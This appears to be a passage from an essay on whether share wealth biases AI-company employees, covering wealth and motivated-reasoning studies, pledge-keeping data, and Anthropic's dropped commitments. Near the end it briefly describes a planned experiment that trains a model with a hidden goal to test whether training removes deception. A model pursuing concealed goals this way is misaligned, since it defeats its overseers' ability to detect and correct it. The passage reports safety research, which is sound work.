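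Bendahan's leaders also had an unusually clear choice. They could see exactly how much they were taking and from how many people, and they had just heard that almost everyone thought it was wrong. Most of the leaders who gained power still took the money. An executive who releases a model early can believe, perhaps correctly, that her company is more careful than its rivals, that the revenue will pay for safety research, and that a delay would help someone worse. The game gave leaders almost no such justification for taking the money.

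## Studies of what wealth and share ownership do to people's views

A researcher who gets rich from her shares may never control anyone else's pay, unlike the leaders in Bendahan's experiment. But the money could still make her care less about people who have less than she does, or think better of the company that made her rich. Psychologists and economists have looked for both effects, mostly in ordinary people and sometimes with less than $100 at stake.

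### Are richer people less ethical?

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies suggesting that the rich behave worse than other people, and the findings got a lot of press that year. In the first two studies, upper-class drivers broke traffic laws more often. In laboratory studies, upper-class participants were more likely to make unethical decisions and to take valued goods.

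The psychologist Gregory Francis thought the results were too good to be true because all seven studies had found the predicted effect, according to Discover's *Rich people may not be so unethical*. Small studies often miss real effects. If each study had a 60% chance of detecting a true effect, the chance of all seven detecting it would be about 3% (0.6^7 ≈ 0.028). Seven positive results out of seven therefore suggest that some unsuccessful studies went unreported, or that the researchers had enough freedom in their analysis to get positive results from studies that would otherwise have failed.

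Attempts to repeat the studies have mostly failed to find the same results. In the seventh study, the difference between classes disappeared when the researchers prompted people to think well of greed. Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) repeated it four times in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, and found no such effect when they pooled their results with the original. Three of the four attempts also found no overall link between class and unethical behaviour. Piff's team noticed that the replication paper had reported some results with the wrong sign, but its *Corrigendum* (2017) did not change the main conclusion. Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated the driving studies and found no evidence that people of higher status behave worse, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*.

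A few other studies did find Piff's pattern. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2015) found that upper-class people were more willing than others to cheat for their own benefit, but lower-class people were more willing to cheat for someone else's. A donor who breaks rules to have more to give away would be cheating both for themselves and for others.

Large surveys suggest the opposite of what Piff found. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) reports eight studies of representative samples from several countries, with more than 30,000 people in some samples. Higher-class people were more likely to volunteer and to give to charity, and they gave a larger percentage of their income. But much of this evidence is self-reported, and the rich may feel more pressure than others to look generous.

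Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided that problem by studying people who didn't know anyone was watching. Wearing the Dutch mail company's uniform, they delivered letters addressed to somebody else to 180 rich and 180 poor households in one city. The rich households' average wealth was about €2.5 million, more than 90 times that of the poor ones. The recipients could see through the envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and a gift of €5 or €20, either as cash or as a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use.

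| What the household received | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's letter with cash | 77% | 28% |
| Someone else's letter with a transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| An envelope with a €20 reward for posting it | 69% | 60% |

The transfer card matters most because neither rich nor poor households had anything to gain by stealing it. Returning it took only a few minutes, yet the rich households did so far more often. The €20 reward brought the poor households' return rate close to that of the rich, so they evidently could post a letter when they had a reason to. Financial strain probably explains part of the difference. The poor households' return rate fell by about eight percentage points with each week that passed since payday, while the rich showed no such pattern.

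A three-minute favour in one Dutch city is a narrow test of character, but the experiment was large enough to detect an opposite effect as large as Piff's. Andreoni and colleagues calculated that 23 households of each kind per treatment would be enough for that, and they had 90.

In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires*, Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) asked Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank to divide money between themselves and people on low incomes. The millionaires gave more than participants in earlier experiments had. Losing €100 matters little to a millionaire, which makes the result less impressive, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth makes people stingy.

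So the evidence that rich people are generally less ethical is weak. But these studies all compare rich people with poor people, and none follows the same people as their wealth changes. If generous people got rich more often and then became less generous, the rich could still look more generous than average. An employee at an AI company deciding whether to trust her future self needs evidence about whether gaining money changes people.

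### When chance decides who gets rich

Lotteries are close to an experiment on wealth, because luck decides which players win and how much. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners. Winning more made people more hostile to estate taxes, which their heirs might now have to pay, and slightly more hostile to government redistribution. It had little effect on their broader views about inequality or about the government's duty to insure people against misfortune.

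*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) compares British lottery winners' views before and after they won. After a win, people became less egalitarian and more likely to support a right-wing party, and bigger wins produced bigger shifts. Most of the prizes were modest, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a fortune. It is also easier to see why winning would make someone want lower taxes than why it would make them stop worrying about a danger that threatens rich and poor alike.

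Money can also take people away from a cause by letting them stop working, though this effect seems limited. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) found that Swedish lottery winners earned only modestly less from work after winning, though the reduction lasted. A safety researcher who enjoys her job might well stay after she can afford to leave.

Economists have tested the effect of owning shares separately from the effect of being rich. Unlike a lottery winner, whose money is safe whatever happens to the lottery company, a researcher who still holds shares in an AI company has a financial reason to defend it and to follow its fortunes every day.

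### Giving people shares

Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, gave shares to Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israelis to a control group or a larger group that could trade assets for up to seven weeks. Each trader started with about $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian shares, or in vouchers for buying shares. Every week, traders could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings. They lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

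The researchers sent no political messages. They also asked about politics in separate surveys, so that participants wouldn't connect their votes with their shares. This seems to have worked, since only eight traders mentioned politics when asked what the study might teach researchers, and most of those had the effect backwards.

In the control group, 25% voted for left-wing parties, which in Israel mainly means parties that want to restart peace talks with the Palestinians. Among people offered assets, 31% did. They were also less likely to vote for right-wing parties (31%, compared with 36% of the control group), although that difference is less certain. Traders also became more willing to accept specific concessions for peace, such as dividing Jerusalem.

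Greed doesn't seem to explain the shift to the left, even though Israeli share prices tended to fall when polls moved to the right. Jha and Shayo made a third of the asset group cash out the weekend before the election, so these people had no shares to protect when they voted. On a scale from 0 for a right-wing vote to 1 for a left-wing vote, they moved left by about 0.08, compared with 0.04 for people who could keep trading. Starting with $100 also had little more effect than starting with $50. Traders didn't expect a peace agreement to make them personally better off, but they did become more optimistic about what it would do for Israel's economy.

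The effect on voting persisted after people no longer held the shares. A year later, the researchers asked 943 of the participants how they would vote if there were an election that day, and those from the asset group were about five percentage points more likely to choose the left. Their support for peace concessions, however, no longer clearly differed from the control group's. Some had also gone on to invest their own money, so their experience of investing hadn't ended with the experiment.

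Moses Shayo then ran a similar experiment in England with Yotam Margalit. *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* examines whether people change because they own shares, because they enjoy the game of investing, or because they follow the market. According to their VoxEU summary, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, they recruited 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never bought shares. Some participants invested £50 in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce over six weeks. Others invested pretend money, or put real money into assets that followed the results of American sports teams.

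Margalit and Shayo found that people who invested real money in real companies moved to the right on questions such as whether success comes from luck and whether government should reduce inequality. The shift was 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. People who played with pretend money showed no detectable change, and the change among sports investors was small enough to be chance. This suggests that the excitement of betting isn't enough to shift people's views, and that they have to own something in the market.

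The English investors also came to favour markets more. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in shares rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from a base of roughly 24%, but support for spending on unemployment assistance didn't change. It made little difference how well a person's own investments had done, and most of the overall shift was still there a year later.

Owning shares therefore moved Israelis to the left on peace and English people to the right on economics. In both countries, owners moved towards policies that people generally expect to be good for share prices. If owning shares in an AI company has the same effect, an employee with shares could become less keen on rules that would slow the company down, even if she never consciously thinks about her own finances.

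### Did the investors learn something?

Chance decided who got shares in both experiments, so selection can't explain the difference between the groups. Constraint can't either, since nobody could punish Israelis for how they voted. But the shares may have informed people rather than biased them, because people who follow the economy may discover real costs of conflict that they had ignored. Jha and Shayo cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that a two-state peace would make Israelis $123 billion better off over ten years. If that is roughly right, voters who became more optimistic about the economic effects of peace had become more accurate.

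AI employees can likewise argue that they might think better of their company because they know more about it, since they see how it tests its models and how its managers react to bad results. The Israeli results support this only partly. Traders read more financial news and knew more about the stock market's recent performance, but they didn't know more about politics or the rest of the economy. They may have given more weight to considerations they already knew.

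The kind of asset also matters. Most of Jha and Shayo's participants could trade a national index, a bank or a telephone company, which all lose value when the whole country does badly. The researchers expected that large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict would have had a weaker effect on support for peace. Shares in an AI company are more like those stakes, because they can rise when the company moves fast and its competitors can't keep up. Someone who owns a broad index fund has more reason to worry about the harm one reckless AI company could do to everyone else.

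These results are a poor guide to the effect of a $10 million stake. If $100 has barely more effect than $50, most of the change probably comes from owning anything at all, and a much larger amount might add little. But Jha and Shayo warn that larger stakes could give people a direct financial motive that $100 doesn't. Most AI employees also chose to work in the industry and have thought about it for years, so their views may be harder to change than those of someone who has never bought a share. In Israel, the shares had no measurable effect on votes in the West Bank or around Jerusalem, where many voters are very religious and have a strong personal interest in the disputed territory.

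### Believing what pays

If an employee who owns shares in her company says it is safe, she may be lying to protect the share price, or owning the shares may have led her to believe it. An outsider can't easily tell which, but experimenters can by paying people for accurate answers given in private.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants read the same evidence and then negotiated a settlement in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who played the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those who played the driver. Participants seem to have believed their guesses, since exaggerating could only have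 lost them the bonus.

When participants learned their role before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same incentives by the time they negotiated, so the bias came from how they read the evidence. People who already knew their side read it in that side's favour, while the others had to read it more fairly.

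Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found a similar bias in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, in which people valued a company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played auditors working for one side. Both their public and private valuations favoured the side they were attached to, even though they had a clear incentive to be objective in private. This suggests that the auditors believed their valuations and were not merely telling their client what it wanted to hear.

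Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) used timing again in *Bribing the Self*. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and were offered a commission for recommending a particular one. Some heard about the commission before evaluating the investments, and others only after forming an opinion. The advisers who heard early gave more biased advice. Everyone knew about the commission when they made their recommendation, so advisers in either group could have lied outright to get it. Many apparently wanted the money but also wanted to think of themselves as honest, which was easier if they hadn't yet decided which investment was better.

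These experiments are the best evidence in this section for motivated reasoning. They also fit the AI industry better than the studies of drivers and letters, because nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be and well-informed people disagree about which company is most careful. That uncertainty makes it easier for people to believe what suits them. Incentives tilted judgement in the experiments, but people still learned something from the evidence. A $14,500 gap in a $100,000 case is large, but both sides were still trying to guess the same number.

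Motivated reasoning also affects people who don't own shares. A researcher at a nonprofit funded by donors worried about AI may lose her job if everyone decides that AI is safe, so she has an incentive to read ambiguous evidence as alarming. Her stake is usually much smaller than that of an early OpenAI employee, but a few dollars and an assigned role were enough to bias Babcock's participants. An outsider still has to examine both people's arguments to find out whether either is right.

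The timing results suggest that someone considering a job at an AI company could guard against bias by writing down what she thinks of its safety work before she hears what it will pay her, and rereading the note after a few years there. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a remedy for people who have already chosen a side. When they asked negotiators to list the weaknesses of their own case, 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% without the exercise. An employee with shares can do the same by writing the best case that her company is making the world more dangerous. Telling her to be objective would probably achieve less, since biased people usually believe they are already objective.

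### A closer test for AI

An AI company could run a much more direct test on its own staff without giving anyone extra shares. Suppose two engineers take similar jobs a month apart, each with a grant worth $1 million, and a funding round raises the share price from $20 to $60 in between. The first gets 50,000 shares and the second about 16,700. If the price later reaches $200, the first engineer's shares would be worth $10 million and the second's $3.3 million, mostly because of when they started.

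Comparing many such pairs would show whether the richer engineers judge their employer more kindly. An anonymous survey would reduce the pressure to please managers. The researchers could also pay engineers for accurate predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many serious faults outside testers will find in the company's next model. If the richer engineers are too optimistic even when optimism costs them money, they probably believe what they say. The study would also need similar engineers who own no shares, because comparing only shareholders would miss any effect that is the same however many shares someone owns. The Israeli results suggest there may be such an effect.

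## How often people keep pledges and commitments

The experiments with shares followed people for about a year. Someone who joins an AI company planning to give her money away later may have to stay committed for ten years. Several records cover people who made long commitments, but the definition of keeping a promise varies so much between records that the same group can look reliable or unreliable.

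A simple formula makes records of different lengths comparable:

*annual drop-out rate = 1 − S^(1/t)*

Here S is the share of people still committed after t years. If half remain after five years, the dropout rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 13% a year. Dividing 50% by five gives 10%, which is too low because each year's losses come out of a smaller group. At 10% a year, 59% would still be committed after five years.

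### Small samples of committed people

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) counted people he had met about five years earlier, during his first year in effective altruism. He included only those who had identified with the movement for at least six months, had taken some action, such as running a local group, and had stayed in touch with him. He put 16 in a "50%" group, for whom the movement was a top priority, and 22 in a "10%" group, for whom it was one factor among several. The percentages are rough labels for dedication, and some of these people gave time rather than money.

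After five years, nine of the 16 were still at about 50%, and eight of the 22 were still at about 10%. Those are annual drift rates of 10.9% and 18.3%, respectively. Savoie didn't count people who switched causes as having drifted. Most of those who drifted had earlier told him they were confident they would stay altruistic.

Savoie's quick look suggested that about five of the seven people who left the 50% group had only moved down to 10%, rather than leaving the movement altogether. If giving at least 10% counts as keeping the commitment, roughly 14 of the 16 kept it, and the annual dropout rate falls from 10.9% to 2.6%. For the employee in the first section who waits eight years to give $5 million, the lower rate raises the expected donation from about $2.0 million to about $4.0 million.

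Savoie also suspected that he had lost touch with the less dedicated people and so left them out of his count. The combined dropout rate for the 38 people he counted is 14.9% a year. If he had forgotten another ten, the rate would be 18.8% if all ten had dropped out and 10.9% if all ten had stayed.

A reader responded by looking at a different group, the 17 people who started the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011. Most were students at the time and volunteered a few hours a week. From public information, he judged that about 75% were still highly dedicated 6.5 years later, a dropout rate of 4.3% a year. But he had found nothing about four of them, one of whom later went back to work for the Centre. Someone he had counted as dedicated later stopped really identifying with the movement.

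The EA Survey, conducted every year or two among people in the movement, reaches far more people but has a similar gap. People who have left have little reason to fill it in, and some who still give may not bother. Suppose researchers can find 60 of 100 respondents again five years later. If the other 40 have all left, the dropout rate is 9.7% a year. If half of them are still giving but ignored the survey, it is 4.4%. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, warns that such samples involve people with very different levels of engagement, so comparing the samples can mislead.

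### Members who stop reporting their gifts

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. It had roughly 9,000 members in 2023 and 2024, so chance affects its records much less than Savoie's. It reports that 1,450 people took the pledge in those two years and 103 pledges ended, which means about 0.6% of members formally gave up each year.

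But members can stop giving without telling anyone. Giving What We Can estimates that 59% of them record a donation in the first year of their pledge. If the other 41% had all broken their pledge, the drop-out rate for that year would be about 70 times the rate of formal resignations. Neither rate is a believable measure of broken pledges, because some members give without reporting it, and others forget they signed and so never resign.

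*GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* uses reporting as a decent proxy for keeping the pledge, since nobody knows what members actually do. Staff at Giving What We Can thought the share of members who report levels off at around 30%. A reader who charted the figures was less sure, because reporting rates in newer and larger groups of members were still falling by perhaps 5% a year as they approached that level. The decline slows over time, so the constant rate in the first section's model is probably too pessimistic about people who have already given for ten years.

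Giving What We Can has an interest in showing that its members keep their pledges. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimates that each dollar the organisation spent caused $6 of donations, an estimate that depends partly on how much members will give in future. However, a critic calculated from the same evaluation that unrecorded donations accounted for only about 12% of the claimed impact, so the organisation doesn't seem to assume that members who don't report their donations are giving in full.

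### The Giving Pledge after fifteen years

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise has no legal force, and the organisers don't track who has given what. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, estimates what signers have given. The institute is a progressive think tank that is critical of billionaires' foundations.

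The report found that 57 American individuals, couples or families signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, and that 32 of them are still billionaires. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, has given away more than half of their wealth, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. On average, the 32 have given 17.8%. Of the 22 American signers who have died, eight gave at least half and 13 gave less, though some estates are still unsettled. The report doesn't account for the remaining signer.

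The figure for living signers is weak evidence of broken promises, because they can still keep the pledge in their wills. The calculation also understates early gifts. Collins and colleagues divide a signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's current wealth, which includes growth in the money the signer kept but not in the gifts. John Doerr, an early investor in Google, and his wife Anne gave their foundation $34 million between 2001 and 2016, much of it in shares. By this method they have given it about 0.3% of their wealth, but the shares rose so much that the foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants.

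Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, reports that the Giving Pledge complained of "incomplete data" and said the review excluded gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. But the review did count gifts to foundations. Collins and colleagues estimate that 80% of the $206 billion given by the 2010 signers went to foundations, and they count the Arnolds as having kept the pledge although most of their money went to their own foundation. The data are incomplete, since donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors and some people prefer to give anonymously. But the 32 billionaires are still worth $908 billion, so for them to have given half by this measure, their hidden gifts would have to be more than three times as large as all the known ones.

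Chuck Collins doesn't blame the signers. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025) that their fortunes grow faster than they give. The 32 are 283% richer than in 2010, or about 9.4% a year compounded. At that rate, a signer would have to give away about 8.6% of their fortune every year to keep it from growing. Giving away that much well is hard, but that difficulty isn't a constraint in the sense used here, because nobody is stopping them from giving.

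Very few of the 256 signers have openly withdrawn, and the one known withdrawal amounts to far less than 0.1% a year. Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*, reports that the letter from Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the website in 2024 without explanation, and that Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 he was "amending" his pledge to fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures. The investor Peter Thiel says he has urged about a dozen signers to leave and that most of those he talked to regretted signing. The organisation replied that many signers have already met their commitments (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*).

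Fewer people are signing the Giving Pledge. Ninety-six joined in the first two years, but only four had joined in 2026 by early December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026), which relays a CNN report. Sam Altman signed in 2024. Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei haven't, though Amodei and his co-founders have made a separate promise. Cowen (2026), in *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'*, welcomes the decline and thinks the pledge was always more about image than substance. Signing is a poor guide to giving. George Soros never signed, but Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that he has given away 76% of his fortune.

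Here are the rates that these records imply.

| People counted | What "keeping" means | Share and period | Annual drop-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 50% group | Still at about 50% | 9 of 16 after 5 years | 10.9% |
| Savoie's 50% group | Still at 10% or more | About 14 of 16 after 5 years | 2.6% |
| Savoie's 10% group | Still at about 10% | 8 of 22 after 5 years | 18.3% |
| First team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Still highly dedicated | About 75% of 17 after 6.5 years | 4.3% |
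| Giving What We Can members | Hasn't ended the pledge | About 99% after 2 years | 0.6% |
| New Giving What We Can members | Recorded a donation | 59% in the first year | 41% |
| Giving Pledge signers who died | Gave at least half | 8 of 22 after 15 years at most | At least 6.5% |

The last row is the least meaningful, because a signer who dies without having given half didn't necessarily drop out in any particular year. Savoie's and the Centre's figures are probably the most useful to someone planning to give, despite the tiny samples, because they are attempts to measure what people did. They support a guess that between 3% and 18% of people drop out each year, which is too wide a range to settle whether waiting is wise.

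### Does getting richer make people drop out?

None of these records tracks both people's incomes and their commitment over time. The reasons Savoie heard were mostly life changes, such as starting work, moving to another city, marrying or having children. Leaving university for a job usually raises people's incomes, but it also separates them from the friends who shared their commitment and leaves them less free time.

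Savoie combined several real cases into a fictional one that shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a broken pledge. A student runs a local group and takes the 10% pledge, then starts a relationship with someone who doesn't share her interest. She takes a consulting job, partly because her partner's family approves of it and partly because she expects to donate. She spends her first pay on settling in and saves the next, and ends up giving a little over 1%. By then she has more money than before, but she has also lost her group.

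Social ties come up repeatedly in the other evidence. *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA* (Jurczyk, 2020) found that connection with the community and a sustainable lifestyle were associated with less drift. People also thought they were less likely to drift than others in the movement, which can't be true of everyone. A researcher who had interviewed members for another project thought that those who joined because of their friends were more likely to drift once their friends changed, and noticed that many who had joined this way held senior jobs in the movement. A job at an AI company changes a person's income and colleagues at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change mattered, even with good records of people who took such jobs.

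Some evidence suggests that wealth doesn't always lead people to abandon their pledges. One reader of Giving What We Can's data concluded that most members give less over time and eventually stop, but that the average donation rises because 5–10% of members are very wealthy and give more. These members may have been unusually committed before they got rich, but wealth didn't stop them from giving. The Giving Pledge can't show whether getting rich changes people's commitment, since its signers were already billionaires or close to it when they signed. Nobody has followed a large group of ordinary employees whose shares suddenly made them worth $20 million.

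### Ways to bind a future self

Someone who doesn't trust her future self can limit what she will be able to do later. The options differ in how much they commit her to and how much she has to give up.

| Device | What she can no longer do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Outright gift to a charity | Take the money back or move it elsewhere | She can't respond if the charity gets worse or a better one appears |
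| Donor-advised fund | Spend the money on herself | Minimum deposits, often a narrow choice of investments, and no guarantee that the money goes out soon |
| Foundation with outside trustees | Change its purpose or spend its money alone | Salaries and legal work, and trustees who may have bad judgement or follow an outdated purpose |
| Giving every year | Keep money she has already given | She loses the growth and whatever she would have learned by waiting |
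| Public promise | Back out without people noticing | Embarrassment if she changes her mind for good reasons |
| Cap on personal spending | Get used to an expensive life, while she keeps to it | Less for her family, and a cap she resents may drive her out |

Savoie recommends donor-advised funds to people who haven't decided where to give. These funds protect well against selfishness, but a donor who stops worrying about AI can still send the money to her old university. Donors also need assets they are allowed to transfer, and OpenAI once refused to let Beth Barnes move her shares into such a fund.

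A foundation binds its founder much less if she or her family controls it. AOL's founder, Steve Case, and his wife sit on the board of his foundation. Over five years, it paid its trustees and best-paid staff about $1.6 million and made roughly $0.9 million in grants, according to Collins and colleagues. Outside trustees would be freer to object, unless the founder appoints her friends.

Charities can still benefit from a company's growth when donors give shares early. The Doerrs' shares rose after they had given them away, so the gains went to charity. An AI employee who is allowed to donate shares could do the same, and she couldn't later decide to keep the profit. But if the company fails, both she and the charity lose.

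A public promise is the easiest way to commit yourself and probably the weakest. Armstrong's letter disappeared, and he lost only some goodwill. A spending cap isn't legally binding either, but it counters the ordinary process in Savoie's story, where each new expense looks reasonable.

Warren Buffett's giving shows the value of flexibility. In 2006 he set aside most of his shares for charity, and each year he gave the Gates Foundation 5% of what remained, on condition that it spend the previous year's gift in full. After twenty such payments, about 36% of the shares are still left (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Lake (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* that he stopped the payments in 2026, despite what he had called a lifetime pledge, while distancing himself from Gates during the Epstein investigation. He could do so only because he hadn't given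 everything in 2006.

Buffett broke his promise to one foundation but did not abandon his larger pledge. He died in December 2026, having given away more than $76 billion in shares, and his three children have until the end of 2034 to distribute the rest, according to The Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the billionaire endgame*. He was still worth about $158 billion, so he had given about 32% by Collins's measure. If his children do as he asked, the figure will exceed 99%.

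At a drop-out rate of 10.9% a year, money that a donor keeps in her own account for five years has a 44% chance of never reaching charity. To make up for that risk, what she learns in those years would have to make each dollar she does give do 78% more good (1 ÷ 0.5625 ≈ 1.78). At a rate of 2.6% a year, 14% more would be enough. A donor-advised fund removes most of the risk and still lets her keep learning, so it is usually better than a private savings account for money she is sure she wants to give.

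### When drifting is learning

Savoie's critics doubted that becoming less involved is always a mistake. One reader imagined someone who cuts her commitment from 50% to 10% after starting a family. She still thinks the cause is important but believes she owes more to her children. He argued that her younger self might not have been disappointed if she had foreseen this change, in which case preventing it would have been a mistake.

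Another reader called commitment devices uncooperative towards one's future self. If someone believes in a plan and three years later no longer does, the later view is probably better informed. Trusting the later view is a good rule of thumb, but it works badly for someone whose shares have vested in the meantime. The experiments on bargaining and auditing showed that people can sincerely come to believe what benefits them financially, so this person may know more three years later but also judge less fairly.

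The hardest cases are those in which someone is content with how she has changed and thinks she has become wiser, but her younger self would have been horrified and called it giving up. A third reader thought there was no neutral option, because someone who takes no precautions is also choosing to accept whatever she becomes.

Observers can also be wrong about this. A mother in the movement wrote that after she had a baby, people kept assuming she no longer wanted a high-impact career, though nobody asked the father whether he wanted to stay at home. She worried that she was missing opportunities that spread mostly by word of mouth. If so, people's assumption made her more likely to drop out.

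What someone does with the money can help show whether they changed their plans because they learned something or because their values drifted. An AI employee may discover after four years that the research she meant to fund doesn't work, or that the danger is smaller than she had feared. Either would be a good reason to give to something else, but keeping the money would need a different explanation.

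## Anthropic's founders: what they changed and what they refused to change

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their money. They also made promises about how they would build AI, many with dates and exact wording, so outsiders can compare them with what the company did later. The company has dropped or loosened several of these promises, but it has also refused to change its position on other points when refusing was expensive.

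### Why a safety company builds leading models

The seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the following year. Financial Express lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start.

Kaplan argued that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. His colleague Evan Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude with a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then check whether standard training removed the hidden goal. Even if training easily removed crude deception from a weak model, it might fail to remove sophisticated deception from a strong one, so the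 result would matter most for the strongest models.

Only a few rich companies can build those models, so the founders concluded that a safety-minded company had to be one of them and needed money from customers and investors. They also hoped competitors would copy Anthropic's safeguards, a process the company calls a "race to the top".

The founders' argument depends on whether researchers have to build leading models to study them. A company could in principle let outsiders run Hubinger's experiment on its model, but it could also refuse or withdraw access. The argument also justifies spending whatever it takes to keep up, with no natural limit. Vox thought a critic could fairly call it self-serving. A leaked 2023 pitch deck shows that Anthropic wanted up to $5 billion over two years for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

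### A promise about the frontier

Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says he heard in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", and that employees gave this as a reason to worry less about the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Bloom in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and says he had the same impression. He now thinks Anthropic's models and coding tools are very clearly at the frontier.

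Employees have disputed that Anthropic broke any such promise. Oliver Habryka, who pressed them about it, concedes that most of the evidence is private. Another commentator, Robert Long, thought the company's official position had never strictly implied the promise, but that Anthropic had strongly given that impression and benefited from it.

By July 2023, anyone who had read Kaplan's interview knew that Anthropic wanted leading models. But the interview came too late for people who had already decided where to work, and a company can keep up with the frontier without advancing it. Mowshowitz's best criticism is that Anthropic should have known people were making major decisions on this basis, yet he saw no sign that anyone there had corrected them, though a short public statement would have been enough.

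### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic at first ruled out investment from the Gulf states on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived. In a leaked 2025 Slack message, he told staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business, and that he was "not thrilled about it".

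Qatar's state fund was then a significant investor in a $13 billion funding round, and Amodei defended the money as a necessary compromise, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic*, a Russian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 and bought more shares later. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion after Anthropic's first day on the stock market.

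Amodei's prediction about who would get richer was therefore correct. In his defence, MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so refusing its investment wouldn't have kept the Emirates out of the industry. It would mainly have left Anthropic with less money than its competitors. Critics can answer that Anthropic gave up the principle once it became expensive, which is when a principle matters. MGX can't outvote the founders, but investors without votes can still pressure a company, as OpenAI's investors did in 2023.

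### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in biology, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards ready, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". A later revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*).

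Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The table below follows Williams and Freund's comparison of the two texts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI.

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No such commitment |
| Competitors lack equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic adds stronger ones only if others do or it has a clear lead |
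| Protecting future models from theft by foreign states | Commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic makes a written case that it has reduced the risks enough | No such requirement at that level |
| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

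Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But it had failed to finish part of its original plan. In 2023 Hubinger cited a commitment to develop the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and nine months later the levels above ASL-3 were still "largely undefined".

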